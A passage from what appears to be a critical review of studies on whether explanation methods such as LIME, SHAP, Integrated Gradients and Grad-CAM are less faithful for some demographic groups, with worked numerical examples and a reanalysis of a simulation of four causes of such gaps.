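- GECO consists of 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The model has to identify the gender, in one version for the whole sentence and in another for its subject only.
- Stereotypes consists of 1,675 such pairs, which the researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write. The model has to decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype.
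- COMPAS is the recidivism dataset turned into short lines of text, with 4,997 men and 1,175 women.

Of all 5,040 results, 72.4% were significant and 54.8% were both significant and had a considerable effect, but these totals combine very different tasks. GECO, in which the model has to predict gender, supplied 2,940 of the results (58%). According to the counts in the paper's tables, roughly 83% of the GECO results were significant, compared with 55% for COMPAS and 48% for Stereotypes. The rates are therefore clearly lower when gender is only one influence among several, though still far above the 5% expected by chance.

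Even the COMPAS figure should be read with caution, because the tests compare all the men with all the women, and a model may predict reoffending more often for one sex. If explanations of "will reoffend" also score differently from explanations of "will not", the difference in predictions alone would create a gap between men and women.

Models trained on ordinary text absorb its biases, so Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from random starting weights, using only GECO. Its sentence pairs are balanced, and the two sentences in a pair are indistinguishable once the gendered words are masked. More than 80% of the 840 results from these models were still significant. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that biased data cannot be the only cause and that the explanation methods can contribute.

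The first half of that conclusion is sound, because these models had never seen any other text, but the second half follows less easily. A model trained on balanced data can still handle its two answers differently. For example, it could answer "female" whenever it finds "she" or "her", and "male" otherwise. It would be right every time, but it would identify women by the presence of those words and men by their absence. An accurate explanation would then score differently for the two sexes, and the same could happen if the two answers were "cat" and "dog".

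Soft comprehensiveness, one of the faithfulness measures, fits this account. In the models trained from scratch, it was higher for sentences about women, meaning that blanking out mainly the words the explanation ranked high lowered the probability of the correct gender more for women than for men. A model that falls back on "male" when it loses information would produce this pattern even if the explanations were equally good for both sexes. English may make such a model more likely, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", which leaves fewer female forms to learn. Soft sufficiency can't confirm the account, because lower scores are better according to the paper's main text but worse according to its formula.

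Other results also suggest that the gaps come from the model and the task. Dhaini and colleagues observe that, for a given model, the faithfulness gaps usually go in the same direction across explanation methods. With the same six methods applied to RoBERTa-large, all 60 GECO runs showed a significant gender difference in sensitivity, while none of the 30 COMPAS runs did. If the methods had a built-in weakness for one gender, it should have appeared in both tasks.

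Dhaini and colleagues found better evidence against the methods when they used the Gini index to measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few words. On the version of GECO whose task concerns the whole sentence, the concentration of LIME and SHAP explanations of RoBERTa-large differed significantly between the genders in all five runs. With plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, it did not differ significantly in any run. The model and sentences were the same, so the choice of method must have caused the discrepancy. But a gender difference in concentration is not necessarily an error, because the model may rely on fewer words for one gender.

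A control experiment could largely settle whether the GECO results are specific to gender. Researchers could train the same models on pairs of sentences that differ only in a neutral word and count how often the explanations of the two answers differ. If the share were again above 80%, the GECO results would show only that two classes seldom get identical scores.

Evidence on larger models is only beginning to appear, and it concerns a different kind of explanation, texts in which a language model describes a feature attribution. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* reports 19 differences between social groups in how faithful these texts are, none of them in the two most expensive models tested.

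### Heat maps for images

An explanation of an image model's prediction is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, that marks the regions the prediction depends on. Grad-CAM, a common method, finds these regions using the gradients in a late layer of the network.

Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, compared the quality of explanation maps for men and women. Their models protect face-recognition systems against people who use a photograph, video or mask of someone else. They trained one model on images of both sexes, one on men only and one on women only. The test set had 53,827 images of men and 19,042 of women.

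The researchers checked the maps with two tests. In the insertion test, they started with a black image and restored the pixels that the map ranked highest, from 5% up to 30% of the image. With a good map, the model's errors fall quickly. In the deletion test, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels of the original image. With a good map, the errors rise quickly. The score in each test is the area under the error curve. Because the models made more errors for one sex from the start, the researchers subtracted that initial difference from the women's curve. The table shows their results for Grad-CAM.

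| Trained on | Insertion (lower is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | men 0.052, women 0.059 | men 0.104, women 0.109 |
| Men only | men 0.067, women 0.078 | men 0.119, women 0.110 |
| Women only | men 0.092, women 0.107 | men 0.118, women 0.125 |

A second method, Grad-CAM++, gave almost the same figures. Huber and colleagues conclude that the tools are biased by gender, but less so for the model trained on both sexes.

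The differences are small, and the two tests agree for only one of the three models, the one trained on men, where the maps are better for men. For the model trained on both sexes, the maps are better for men on the insertion test and better for women on the deletion test. The errors for women are higher on both tests. As with the GECO sentences, the reason may be that the model performs worse on altered images of women, whichever pixels are missing. Blacking out random pixels in images of each sex would test this.

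Huber and colleagues report no significance tests, and they trained each model only once, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between training runs. They also say that the bias in the deletion test runs in the same direction as the bias in the model. The paper's error rates contradict this, because the model trained on men has a higher error rate on men (13.13%) than on women (10.62%), and the model trained on women has a higher error rate on women. They may have swapped the two models in the text by mistake.

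There is even less evidence in medicine, where heat maps could affect a diagnosis. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a 2024 systematic review, describes studies of brain scans, mammograms, chest X-rays and skin lesions. Most of these studies found differences between groups in how well the models diagnose, but they did not compare the quality of explanations.

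*Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) found that one network's accuracy differed between skin-tone groups by 8.1 percentage points when the researchers divided patients into three groups, and by 11.2 points when they used six. Nobody appears to have published an audit of whether heat maps for skin lesions are equally faithful on light and dark skin.

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a 2026 study, tested a pneumonia-detection network on equal numbers of men and women. It compared the network's predictions for the two groups and assessed the heat maps with numerical measures based on anatomy. The study's discussion stresses the differences in predictions. The network separated sick from healthy patients somewhat better in men and gave women more false alarms. This is a reason to examine the explanations for women, but it is not evidence that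 those explanations are worse.

Other medical studies used heat maps to look for bias without checking whether the maps were equally good for all groups. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* planted a known bias in brain images, and the maps highlighted the affected region along with the disease. This design could also be used to audit explanations, because the researchers know where an accurate map should light up. *Reading Race* (2021) trained networks to recognise a patient's race from medical images. A team that included four radiologists inspected a random sample of heat maps from mammograms and could not identify any pattern that explained the predictions. If experts can't tell from a map what the model uses, inspecting maps is unlikely to show which group's maps are more accurate.

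Popoola and Sheppard also cite a 2023 image study by Strauch and colleagues. They report that Strauch and colleagues found Grad-CAM maps were less focused for men and matched the relevant features less well. In contrast, the only consistent advantage Huber and colleagues found was for men. The studies are few and cover different tasks, so the direction of any gap in image explanations is unknown.

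### Which groups fare worse

The tabular audits only partly support the expectation that minorities get worse explanations because models and surrogates see fewer examples of them. In the Adult dataset, LIME's explanations had lower fidelity for men, although men make up two thirds of the data. The appendix of Balagopalan and colleagues lists the worst-explained group only for the GAM and tree surrogates, so it can't directly confirm the LIME result. It is consistent with that result, though, since men are the worst-explained group in three of the four Adult cases.

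In the fourth case, the tree that imitates the neural network, the appendix lists women as the group with worse explanations. But the maximum gap from average was 1.1 points, about a third of the 3.4-point gap between the sexes, and this ratio again suggests that the explanations were worse for men. The appendix may have ranked the groups by AUROC instead of agreement, which would explain the conflict.

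Over all four datasets, the appendix lists the following groups as worst explained by the global surrogates:

| Dataset | Largest group | Smallest group | A group in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 3 | 1 | – |
| LSAC (race) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| MIMIC (sex) | 0 | 4 | – |
| Recidivism (race) | 3 | 1 | – |

The largest group had the worst explanations in 7 of the 16 cases. Balagopalan and colleagues write that the worst-explained groups are generally not the majority, which is true in the other nine cases. But three of those nine come from LSAC, where four of the five groups are minorities, so a minority group would be likely to come last even by chance.

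The largest group in a dataset is also not always the most privileged one. In the recidivism data, the largest group is Black defendants, and their explanations were less faithful than those for white defendants in three of four cases, though by at most 2.3 points. An auditor who checked only the smallest group would have missed this disparity.

Popoola and Sheppard write in their survey that a 2020 study by Begley and colleagues found SHAP and LIME explanations to be significantly less faithful and less stable for minority patients. Dai and colleagues instead describe the same work as an extension of SHAP that explains why a model is unfair. They also present their own audit as the first of its kind, which it would not be if Begley and colleagues had already measured gaps in explanation quality between groups. The claim about minority patients should not count as established unless someone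 confirms it in the original paper.

For text models, the ranking of groups by explanation quality changes with the explanation method. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which human annotators marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive and the group it targeted. The paper measures how well explanations matched the marked words, on a scale from 0 to 1, for posts about eight groups. With BERT and Integrated Gradients, the match was best for posts about women (0.58) and worst for posts about refugees (0.47). With BERT and SHAP, it was best for posts about Arabs (0.45) and worst for posts about Jews (0.37). With RoBERTa, posts about white people had the worst match under both methods.

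The paper gives the gap for BERT and Integrated Gradients as 0.08, although the two group scores differ by 0.11. Refugees and white people are also among the smaller groups in the data, so their scores are less certain. The scores measure agreement with people rather than fidelity to the model. If BERT relied on the wrong words in posts about refugees, a faithful explanation would list those words and get a low score.

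## How the model's shape and the explanation method create gaps

An explanation method can treat everyone's data the same way and still describe one group better than another. LIME, for example, fits a line to the model's predictions near each person's data, and how well the line fits depends on the model's shape there. Settings such as the width of the neighbourhood around each person also matter, because users normally choose them once for everybody.

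### A straight line on a bent model

Suppose a model uses a single feature x and gives each person the score f(x) = max(0, x). The score is 0 for everyone below zero and x for everyone above, so the graph bends at zero. Suppose also that an explanation method fits the line with the smallest average squared error within one unit of the person's x.

For a group at x = 3, the window runs from 2 to 4. The model is straight there, so the line is exact. For a group at x = 0, the window runs from −1 to 1 and includes the bend. To find the best line, it helps to rewrite the model:

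max(0, x) = 0.5x + 0.5|x|

The first term is already a line. The second is symmetric around zero, so its best line is flat at 0.25, its average height over the window. The best line for the whole model is therefore 0.25 + 0.5x. At x = 0 it predicts 0.25, where the model gives 0. It also implies that each extra unit of x adds 0.5 to the score, which is wrong on both sides of the bend.

| Person's position | Model's score | Line's score | Model's slope | Line's slope |
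|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to the left, 1 to the right | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Groups whose data points lie near bends in the model's function get worse explanations, even when every group gets the same procedure. This effect doesn't depend on group size, which may be one reason the audits found no consistent link between group size and explanation quality.

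Many neural networks add up many units of this form, so they can bend in many places. A logistic regression has a smooth S-shaped curve, which bends most where the probability is about 0.2 or 0.8. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that a line fits this curve better than it fits a neural network, which could explain why the gaps in AUROC tended to be smaller for logistic regressions. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in their original paper on LIME that there may be no faithful explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained.

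A user may not notice the problem, because a line that fits the neighbourhood well overall can still fit badly at the person. In the example, the line at x = 0 accounts for 80% of the variation in the model's scores over the window, but the squared error at the person is three times the window's average. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a similar pattern with artificial data. He fitted a simple surrogate around each of 50 points on the boundary where a small neural network switches from one answer to the other. The average squared error was 0.109 close to the points, compared with 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test samples lay that close, so the overall average mostly reflected the error farther away. The quality score that the LIME software returns with each explanation is also a neighbourhood average.

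Distance from the decision threshold can also create a gap, at least when researchers measure fidelity by how often the surrogate and the model reach the same decision. Suppose a bank lends to applicants whom its model scores above 0.60, and the surrogate's scores are 0.05 too high for everybody. The surrogate will wrongly predict approval for an applicant the model scores at 0.57, but not for one it scores at 0.30. If women's scores cluster just below the threshold and men's don't, agreement will be lower for women even though the surrogate's scores are equally accurate for both groups.

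### Window width and the number of samples

A narrower window would help some of the people near the bend. At x = 0.2, a window that reaches only 0.2 to either side no longer crosses the bend, so the line becomes exact. At x = 0, the error in the score shrinks in proportion to the window, but the slope stays at 0.5 at any width. A wider window makes the explanation worse for everyone near enough to the bend. If it reaches four units to either side, the error rises from 0 to 0.06 at x = 3 and from 0.25 to 1 at x = 0.

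The best width therefore differs from person to person. *Green LIME*, a 2025 paper on reducing the computation LIME needs, treats the width as something to specify for each case. It notes that searching for the best width is slow because LIME must be run repeatedly at different widths. The software's default width depends only on the number of features, so it is the same for every group.

Narrow windows also cause a problem in LIME's default version for tables, which divides each numerical feature into four ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg note in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that if the window is too narrow, only fictional people who fall in the same range as the real person on every feature carry any weight. LIME then has no one different to compare them with, so the fitted line is flat.

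More samples can't correct a line that is wrong because of a bend. At x = 3, every sample lies on the same line, so even a handful gives the exact answer. At x = 0, the slope varies from run to run. Its standard deviation falls from about 0.016 with 300 samples to 0.004 with 5,000, but the explanation still settles on the same wrong line.

Experiments on real data show that the number of samples still matters. *ExpProof* (2025), which studies how a company could prove that its explanations are genuine without revealing its model, found that raising LIME's samples from 300 to 5,000 increased fidelity in all cases. The spread of the results shrank clearly only on the German Credit data, where fidelity was also highest. *ExpProof* suggests that the networks trained on that dataset may have had smoother boundaries.

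Another way to deal with bends is to allow them in the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaced LIME's line with a model built from straight pieces joined at bends, which could reproduce max(0, x) exactly. It also drew the samples from a tighter neighbourhood. At LIME's default width, the new method's errors were lower than LIME's on diabetes and wine datasets, but the comparison doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed.

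These experiments report fidelity for whole datasets, not for groups of people. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues had already noted a lack of systematic studies of how LIME's weaknesses affect disadvantaged groups in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024).

### Where the fictional people come from

The original LIME paper describes sampling around the case, but the LIME software for tables works differently. According to its documentation, the software scales the random noise by the means and standard deviations of the whole training set. If the user switches off the four ranges, it also centres the noise on the average person in the training data by default. The user can turn on the "sample_around_instance" option to centre the noise on the case instead.

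LIME does give more weight to fictional people who resemble the real one, but at the default width this only partly corrects the sampling. For normally distributed noise, Garreau and von Luxburg give a formula for where the weighted sample is centred:

Centre = (ν² × mean + σ² × person's value) / (ν² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ν is the width of the window. For a model with nine numerical features, the default width is 0.75 × √9 = 2.25 standard deviations. If the training set has an average age of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 years, the centre for an applicant aged 70 is 45, and fictional people over 65 carry only about 1.4% of the weight. If the model treats pensioners differently from workers, this applicant's explanation will mostly describe how it treats workers. For an applicant aged 42, the centre is 40.3, so the explanation describes people of roughly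 the right age.

The training average also lies closer to the majority. If nine in ten people in the data are men, the overall average of any feature is nine times as far from the women's average as from the men's. LIME can therefore fit its lines for the majority near the majority's own cases, but fit those for the minority near other people's cases. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard likewise warn that minorities with few similar cases in the data are especially vulnerable to unstable attributions and to lines fitted far from real people.

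Burger tested LIME's sampling on the Adult income records, with a random forest as the black box and the four ranges switched off. For each of 250 people, he compared LIME's fictional neighbours with neighbours drawn from the 150 most similar real records. A detector for unusual records flagged 35.9% of LIME's fictional people and 10.1% of real people it had not seen before. On real people near the case, the average squared error was 0.017 with LIME's sampling and 0.006 with the real neighbours. Switching between the two samplings changed the most important feature in 90% of cases, while redrawing the real neighbours changed it in 8%.

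In another part of the experiment, Burger shuffled the features among the real neighbours, which breaks up the natural combinations, and the error hardly changed. This suggests that impossible combinations of features are not to blame. The distance of LIME's samples from the person may matter more, although Burger cautions that the two samplings differ in several ways. He also did not compare groups, so the experiment supports one step in the argument but does not test the effect on minorities.

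Centring the noise on the person causes a different problem by producing fictional people with impossible values. In a separate test, Burger added noise this way to five numerical features of the Adult data, and 73% of the fictional people had such values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Random noise makes the capital gains figure negative half the time for a person with no gains, but only about 2% of the time for a person whose gains are two standard deviations above zero. So the fictional people generated around someone without investments are more often impossible than those generated around an investor, and the model's answers for impossible people may mean little.

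LIME's four ranges can create differences between explanations even if the model is linear. The coefficient for income in effect compares fictional people inside the applicant's income range with those outside it. Suppose the fictional incomes average $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000 in the four ranges, and the model's score rises steadily with income. For an applicant in the third range, the average inside is $60,000 and the average of the other three is also $60,000, so the coefficient is zero and income disappears from her explanation. For an applicant in the top range, the comparison is $120,000 with $40,000, so income looks very important, even though the model gives it the same weight for both applicants.

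A loan officer would take the zero to mean that income didn't matter, though it is arguably correct, since being in the third range is no better on average than being outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg report a similar effect in a variant of LIME that measures closeness by the original values. For the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they narrowed the window from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

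### How many features the explanation keeps

Users usually want explanations with only a few features, and the LIME software keeps at most ten by default. Balagopalan and colleagues varied the number of features in explanations of a neural network trained on the MIMIC intensive-care data, which have 49 features. With fewer features, LIME's fidelity gap between men and women grew. SHAP's gap, which is always zero when the explanation includes every feature, also became significant. The pattern was less regular for global surrogates. Their main LIME results use all the features, so they think those results probably understate the gaps users would see in practice.

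An explanation that lists only a few features is more accurate for people whose scores depend mostly on a few features. Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score above 0.60, the average score is 0.70, and two rejected applicants both score 0.42. For the first, late payments lower the score by 0.16 from the average and income lowers it by 0.12. For the second, seven features lower it by 0.04 each. An explanation that keeps only the two largest values reproduces the first applicant's score exactly. For the second, it gives 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, which implies that the bank should have approved her. If applicants like the second are more common in one group, shortening the explanations lowers fidelity more for that group.

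Ribeiro and colleagues mention that the limit could vary from case to case, but they used a constant one. A variable limit would keep more of the second applicant's reasons, but it would make the list longer.

### The reference point in SHAP and Integrated Gradients

SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain a person's score by comparing the person with a reference point. In SHAP, this is usually a sample of people called the background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that the software fills in an "absent" feature with values from this sample, so changing the sample changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

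An example in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much the choice of background can change SHAP values. The model adds up four features, which have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the case being explained. Against a background of zeros, the SHAP values are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random cases with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Every sign has changed, and the feature with the largest contribution now has the smallest in magnitude. Both sets of SHAP values correctly add up to the difference between the model's output of 10 and its average output on the background. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the background should fit the question the user wants to answer.

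When SHAP uses a random sample of the training data as its baseline, the majority group makes up about the same share of the baseline as it does of the data. Suppose nine in ten applicants are men, and men earn $60,000 on average and women $40,000. The overall average is then $58,000. If the model adds 0.01 to the score for every $1,000 of income, a woman who earns $50,000 gets a SHAP value of −0.08 for income. If the baseline included only women, she would get +0.10. Her income therefore counts against her when she is compared with all applicants, but in her favour when she is compared with other women.

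Using the overall average as the reference point is not discriminatory in the narrow sense, because a man who earns $50,000 also gets −0.08. But the typical man gets +0.02 and the typical woman −0.18. Explanations for women will therefore tend to be longer when length is measured by counting features above a fixed size. This may cause some of the gaps in sparsity. Dai and colleagues found Integrated Gradients and SHAP more prone to gaps between groups. Both methods use a reference point, but testing whether that caused the gaps would require repeating the audit with different reference points.

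In models with bends, the reference point can also change which feature gets the most credit. For example, consider a function that returns the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3. If both reference values are 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature. If they are 2 and 0, it gives the first feature −0.5 and the second 1.5.

SHAP's background data can also create a gap between groups. To estimate a feature's effect, the software combines some of the person's values with values from someone in that data. If nine in ten people in the data are men, nine in ten combinations for a woman mix the two sexes, compared with one in ten for a man. When features such as height or medical history differ by sex, women's explanations therefore rely more on the model's outputs for unusual combinations. This imbalance follows from simple arithmetic, but how much it lowers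 fidelity for minorities would depend on the model.

Giving each group its own average as the reference point makes explanations hard to compare, though it seems an obvious remedy. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give an example with Integrated Gradients. One applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the model treats income the same way for both, their attributions are proportional to 10 and 7, so the applicant with the higher income gets the smaller attribution. With $50,000 as the reference for both, the figures are 10 and 12.

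Popoola and Sheppard prove that separate reference points add a spurious term to the comparison:

Difference in attributions ≈ slope × (difference in values) + slope × (difference in reference points)

Using the same reference for both people removes the second term. The proof assumes that the model's slope is nearly constant between the reference and each person, so its guarantee is weakest where the slope changes most. The result also applies to comparisons of how a model treats two groups, not to whether explanations are equally faithful for both.

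A reference point very close to the person also shrinks the values towards zero. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that a background centred on the case gave non-zero values only for functions with strong curvature or symmetry. In the income example, a woman compared only with people who earn the same as she does would be told that income made no difference.

Some researchers who audit for discrimination use the advantaged group as the reference instead of the population average. The choice matters when the model uses the protected information. Suppose a model adds 0.10 for being a man and nine in ten candidates are men. Relative to the average, men get +0.01 and women get −0.09. Relative to men, men get 0 and women get −0.10, so the whole disadvantage appears in the women's explanations. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that a population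 average could also register bias in a decision that used no protected information, but if the score ignores a feature, replacing that feature's value leaves the score unchanged under either reference.

When Integrated Gradients uses a black image as the reference, black pixels always get zero importance because they don't differ from the reference. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) notes that this underestimates the importance of dark pixels. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses random noise as the reference for skin cancer images instead, because a black reference would give a dark lesion almost no importance, even though dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma.

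The same arithmetic applies to the skin around the lesion. With equal gradients, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 gets more than twice the attribution of one with a brightness of 0.3. A heat map could therefore understate the importance of the surrounding skin more for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin. A white reference would reverse the effect.

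## How thin data and differences between groups create gaps

Gaps in explanation quality can also come from the model's training data. A bank may have few records of women, or records of only some kinds of women, or it may never have recorded a relevant fact. The signs that predict repayment may also differ between women and men. Real groups tend to differ in several of these ways at once, so an audit of real data can't easily show which one causes a gap. Mhasawade and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 people and varied one cause at a time.

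### A simulation of four causes

Each simulated person belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group of equal size and has two features, C and L. C has the same distribution in both groups. L depends partly on C and is on average 0.7 higher in the advantaged group. In the basic version, the outcome depends on a score:

i = 0.5C − 1.5L + 0.5

People with a score above zero have a 90% chance of the positive outcome, and everyone else has a 10% chance. The formula does not include group, so two people with the same C and L have the same chance even if they belong to different groups.

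Mhasawade and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on 70% of the people and used LIME to explain the predictions for the other 30%. The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often LIME's line agreed with the model. The researchers varied four things:

- **Share of the training data.** The disadvantaged group made up between 5% and 50% of the training data, like women in the files of a bank that has had few female customers.
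- **Covariate shift.** The researchers deleted the training records of disadvantaged people whose L was below a threshold, so that the rest covered between 20% and 100% of the group's range. A bank would have such data if it had lent only to women with high incomes and now received applications from all women.
- **Concept shift.** They gave the disadvantaged group a different rule, so that the same C and L predicted a different outcome. For example, several recent credit applications might be a warning sign in a long-term resident but normal for a recent immigrant.
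- **Omitted variable.** They withheld C from the model and increased its direct effect on the outcome in steps. A bank that never asks about savings is in a similar position.

For the first three causes, they trained each model both with and without the protected attribute (here, the group) as an input.

| Cause | Largest gap (percentage points) | Model with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 1.6 | Logistic regression with the attribute |
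| Covariate shift | 4.5 | Neural network with the attribute |
| Concept shift | 27.6 | Neural network without the attribute |
| Omitted variable | 1.6 | Neural network without C |

Concept shift caused a gap about six times as large as the next largest. Having a small share of the data, the usual explanation for poor results in minority groups, was among the least important causes.

### Why a small share mattered so little

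For models without the protected attribute, the group's share made almost no difference to the gap. The neural network's gap was 0.19 points at shares of both 5% and 50%, and the logistic regression's was 0.23 points at 5% and 0.21 at 50%. With about 3,000 people from each group in the test set, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2 points even at 99% fidelity, so these figures are not evidence of a gap.

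The likely reason is that both groups followed the same rule, so a model that learns it from the majority will also be right for the minority. If the training set kept its size of 14,000, a 5% minority was also still 700 people, which is plenty for a rule with two features. The simulation does not cover much harder cases, such as a hospital with twenty patients from some group and fifty measurements for each patient.

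Results from real data also suggest that unequal group sizes are not the whole cause. Balagopalan and colleagues still found gaps after training their black-box models on equal numbers from each group.

### What happens when groups follow different rules

In the concept shift experiment, the score was

i = 0.5C − L + 1.5AL + β(1 − A)L − 0.2

where A is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group. For the advantaged group, the terms with L add up to 0.5L. For the disadvantaged group, they add up to (β − 1)L, so β sets how far the two rules differ.

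| Concept shift | β | Weight of L, advantaged group | Weight of L, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| High | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The setting that Mhasawade and colleagues call a low shift therefore has no shift. At the high setting, a person with C = 1 and L = 0.5 has a score of 0.55 in the advantaged group, with a 90% chance of the positive outcome, and a score of −0.45 in the disadvantaged group, with a 10% chance.

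Without the protected attribute, the neural network's fidelity gap grew from 3.7 points at the moderate setting to 27.6 at the high one, while the logistic regression's stayed below 0.1. The logistic regression gives L the same weight for everybody, so it can't fit opposite rules for the two groups, and LIME's line easily approximates the resulting compromise. But the difference in accuracy between the groups grew with the shift for every model, including the logistic regression. A small fidelity gap can therefore come from a model that is too simple to fit both groups.

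The neural network is flexible enough to learn both rules, but without the protected attribute it has to infer the group from C and L. If the random part of L has a standard deviation of 0.1, as the paper's notation suggests, L alone identifies the group of 87% of people, and L and C together identify more than 99.9%. The network can then apply one rule on one side of a dividing line and the opposite rule on the other. Switching rules adds a bend to the model, and straight-line explanations fail near it.

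As the experiment changed the rules, it also moved the disadvantaged group closer to the point where the chance jumps from 10% to 90%. The group's average distance from that point, measured in units of C and L, is about 0.77 at the low setting, 0.46 at the moderate setting and 0.14 at the high one (0.26 if 0.1 is the variance instead of the standard deviation). The advantaged group's average stays at about 0.76. A line fits worst near the jump, where the model is steepest, and a small error there changes the decision. Some of the 27.6 points may therefore come from this closeness and not from the difference in rules. A simulation that changed the rule but kept both groups equally far from the jump could separate the two effects.

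### When the protected attribute helps and when it hurts

The table compares the gaps, in percentage points, under the least favourable setting for each of three causes.

| Setting | Logistic regression without attribute | Logistic regression with attribute | Neural network without attribute | Neural network with attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% share of the data | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
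| 20% overlap (covariate shift) | 0.05 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 4.46 |
| High concept shift | 0.04 | 0.55 | 27.63 | 5.92 |

Including the attribute narrowed the gap only for the neural network under concept shift. In that case, the outcome depended on the group, and the network no longer had to infer group membership.

Under covariate shift, group membership was a misleading predictor in the training data. A low L raises the score in the basic formula, so deleting members of the disadvantaged group with a low L removed mostly people with positive outcomes and left mostly people with negative ones. A model given group membership as an input can learn to associate the disadvantaged group with negative outcomes, which is wrong for the full population in the test. Without that input, a model can learn about people with a low L from the advantaged group, where at least one in nine people have an L below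 the disadvantaged group's average.

Mhasawade and colleagues draw a general rule from these results. Including the group attribute leads to smaller gaps if the outcome depends on the group even among people with the same other features. Otherwise, leaving it out leads to smaller gaps. The rule fits the neural network but not the logistic regression, whose gap under high concept shift was larger with the attribute than without it. The rule is also hard to apply because a bank would have to know how group, features and repayment are causally related.

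For the neural network with the attribute, the paper gives a gap of 0.52 points at a share of 5% and 1.1 points at a share of 50%, but describes this change as a drop, so at least one of the two numbers must be a misprint.

### What happened with real income data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on the Adult income records, with sex as the group, weekly working hours as L, and nationality as C. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted income with about 78% accuracy for men and 91% for women.

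Sample size mattered more here, at least for logistic regression. As the men's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%, the gap between the worst-explained group and the average fell from 3.8 to 1.4 points for one logistic regression and from 2.1 to 1.1 for the other. (Only one of the two used sex as an input, and the paper is inconsistent about which.) For the neural networks, the gap fell by 0.9 points without sex as an input and by 0.03 with it. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the relationships in Adult are too nonlinear for a logistic regression to capture, so its performance depends on who is in the training data.

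The paper's text describes these figures as gaps between the sexes, but they match the scale of its graph of gaps from the average. The gap between the sexes was probably about three times as large, because that is the ratio in every experiment for which the paper lists both measures. As in the earlier audit of Adult, this ratio means the explanations were less faithful for men.

The other results mostly fail to confirm the simulation:

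- **Concept shift.** The relation between working hours and income differed between the sexes, though the researchers accepted a p-value of up to 0.1 as evidence. Including sex widened the neural network's gap from 6.7 to 7.8 points, whereas including the group in the simulation had narrowed it.
- **Omitted variable.** Leaving out nationality narrowed the neural network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points. In the simulation, leaving out C had widened it.
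- **Covariate shift.** The researchers restricted the men in the training data to those who worked less than a certain number of hours. When they tightened the limit from 100 hours to 20, the neural network's gap from the average rose from 2.9 to 4.6 points without sex as an input, as expected. With sex as an input, it fell from 2.9 to 0.5.

The fall to 0.5 may have occurred because men who work less than 20 hours a week seldom earn more than $50,000. A network given sex as an input may learn to predict a low income for nearly all of these men, which is easy to imitate.

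The paper's abstract describes the Adult findings on concept shift and omitted variables as consistent with the simulation, but the tables show both effects in the opposite direction. The simulation is good evidence that differences between groups can create large gaps, but it does not identify the cause of the gap in Adult.

The evidence is also limited to one explanation method, simple artificial rules and one real dataset. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest testing other methods such as SHAP, but that would require a measure other than agreement. They also call for test datasets with known causes and adjustable differences between groups.

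The researchers switched off LIME's four ranges, and in that mode its fictional people cluster by default around the average person in the training data. Deleting part of a group therefore changes both the model and the people with whom LIME compares each case. The experiments can't show how much of a gap comes from each change.

### Group information in the other features

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model does not remove information about group membership. Balagopalan and colleagues left it out of all their main models but could still predict it from the remaining features better than chance in all four datasets.

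Apart from randomness in the explanation method, whether a surrogate agrees with the black box for a given person depends only on that person's features. If the features had the same distribution in both groups, the average agreement would be the same too. A true fidelity gap is therefore possible only if the features carry some information about the group. Balagopalan and colleagues make a version of this argument for people with the same actual outcome.

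Groups can also differ a great deal without a large gap in fidelity. Both recidivism models in the same audit had a parity gap of about 22 points between the racial groups, larger than either Adult model's, yet LIME's fidelity differed by at most 2.4 points between those groups.

To test whether group information causes gaps, the researchers took two datasets and kept only the features that had no mutual information with the protected attribute. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero if the variables are unrelated.

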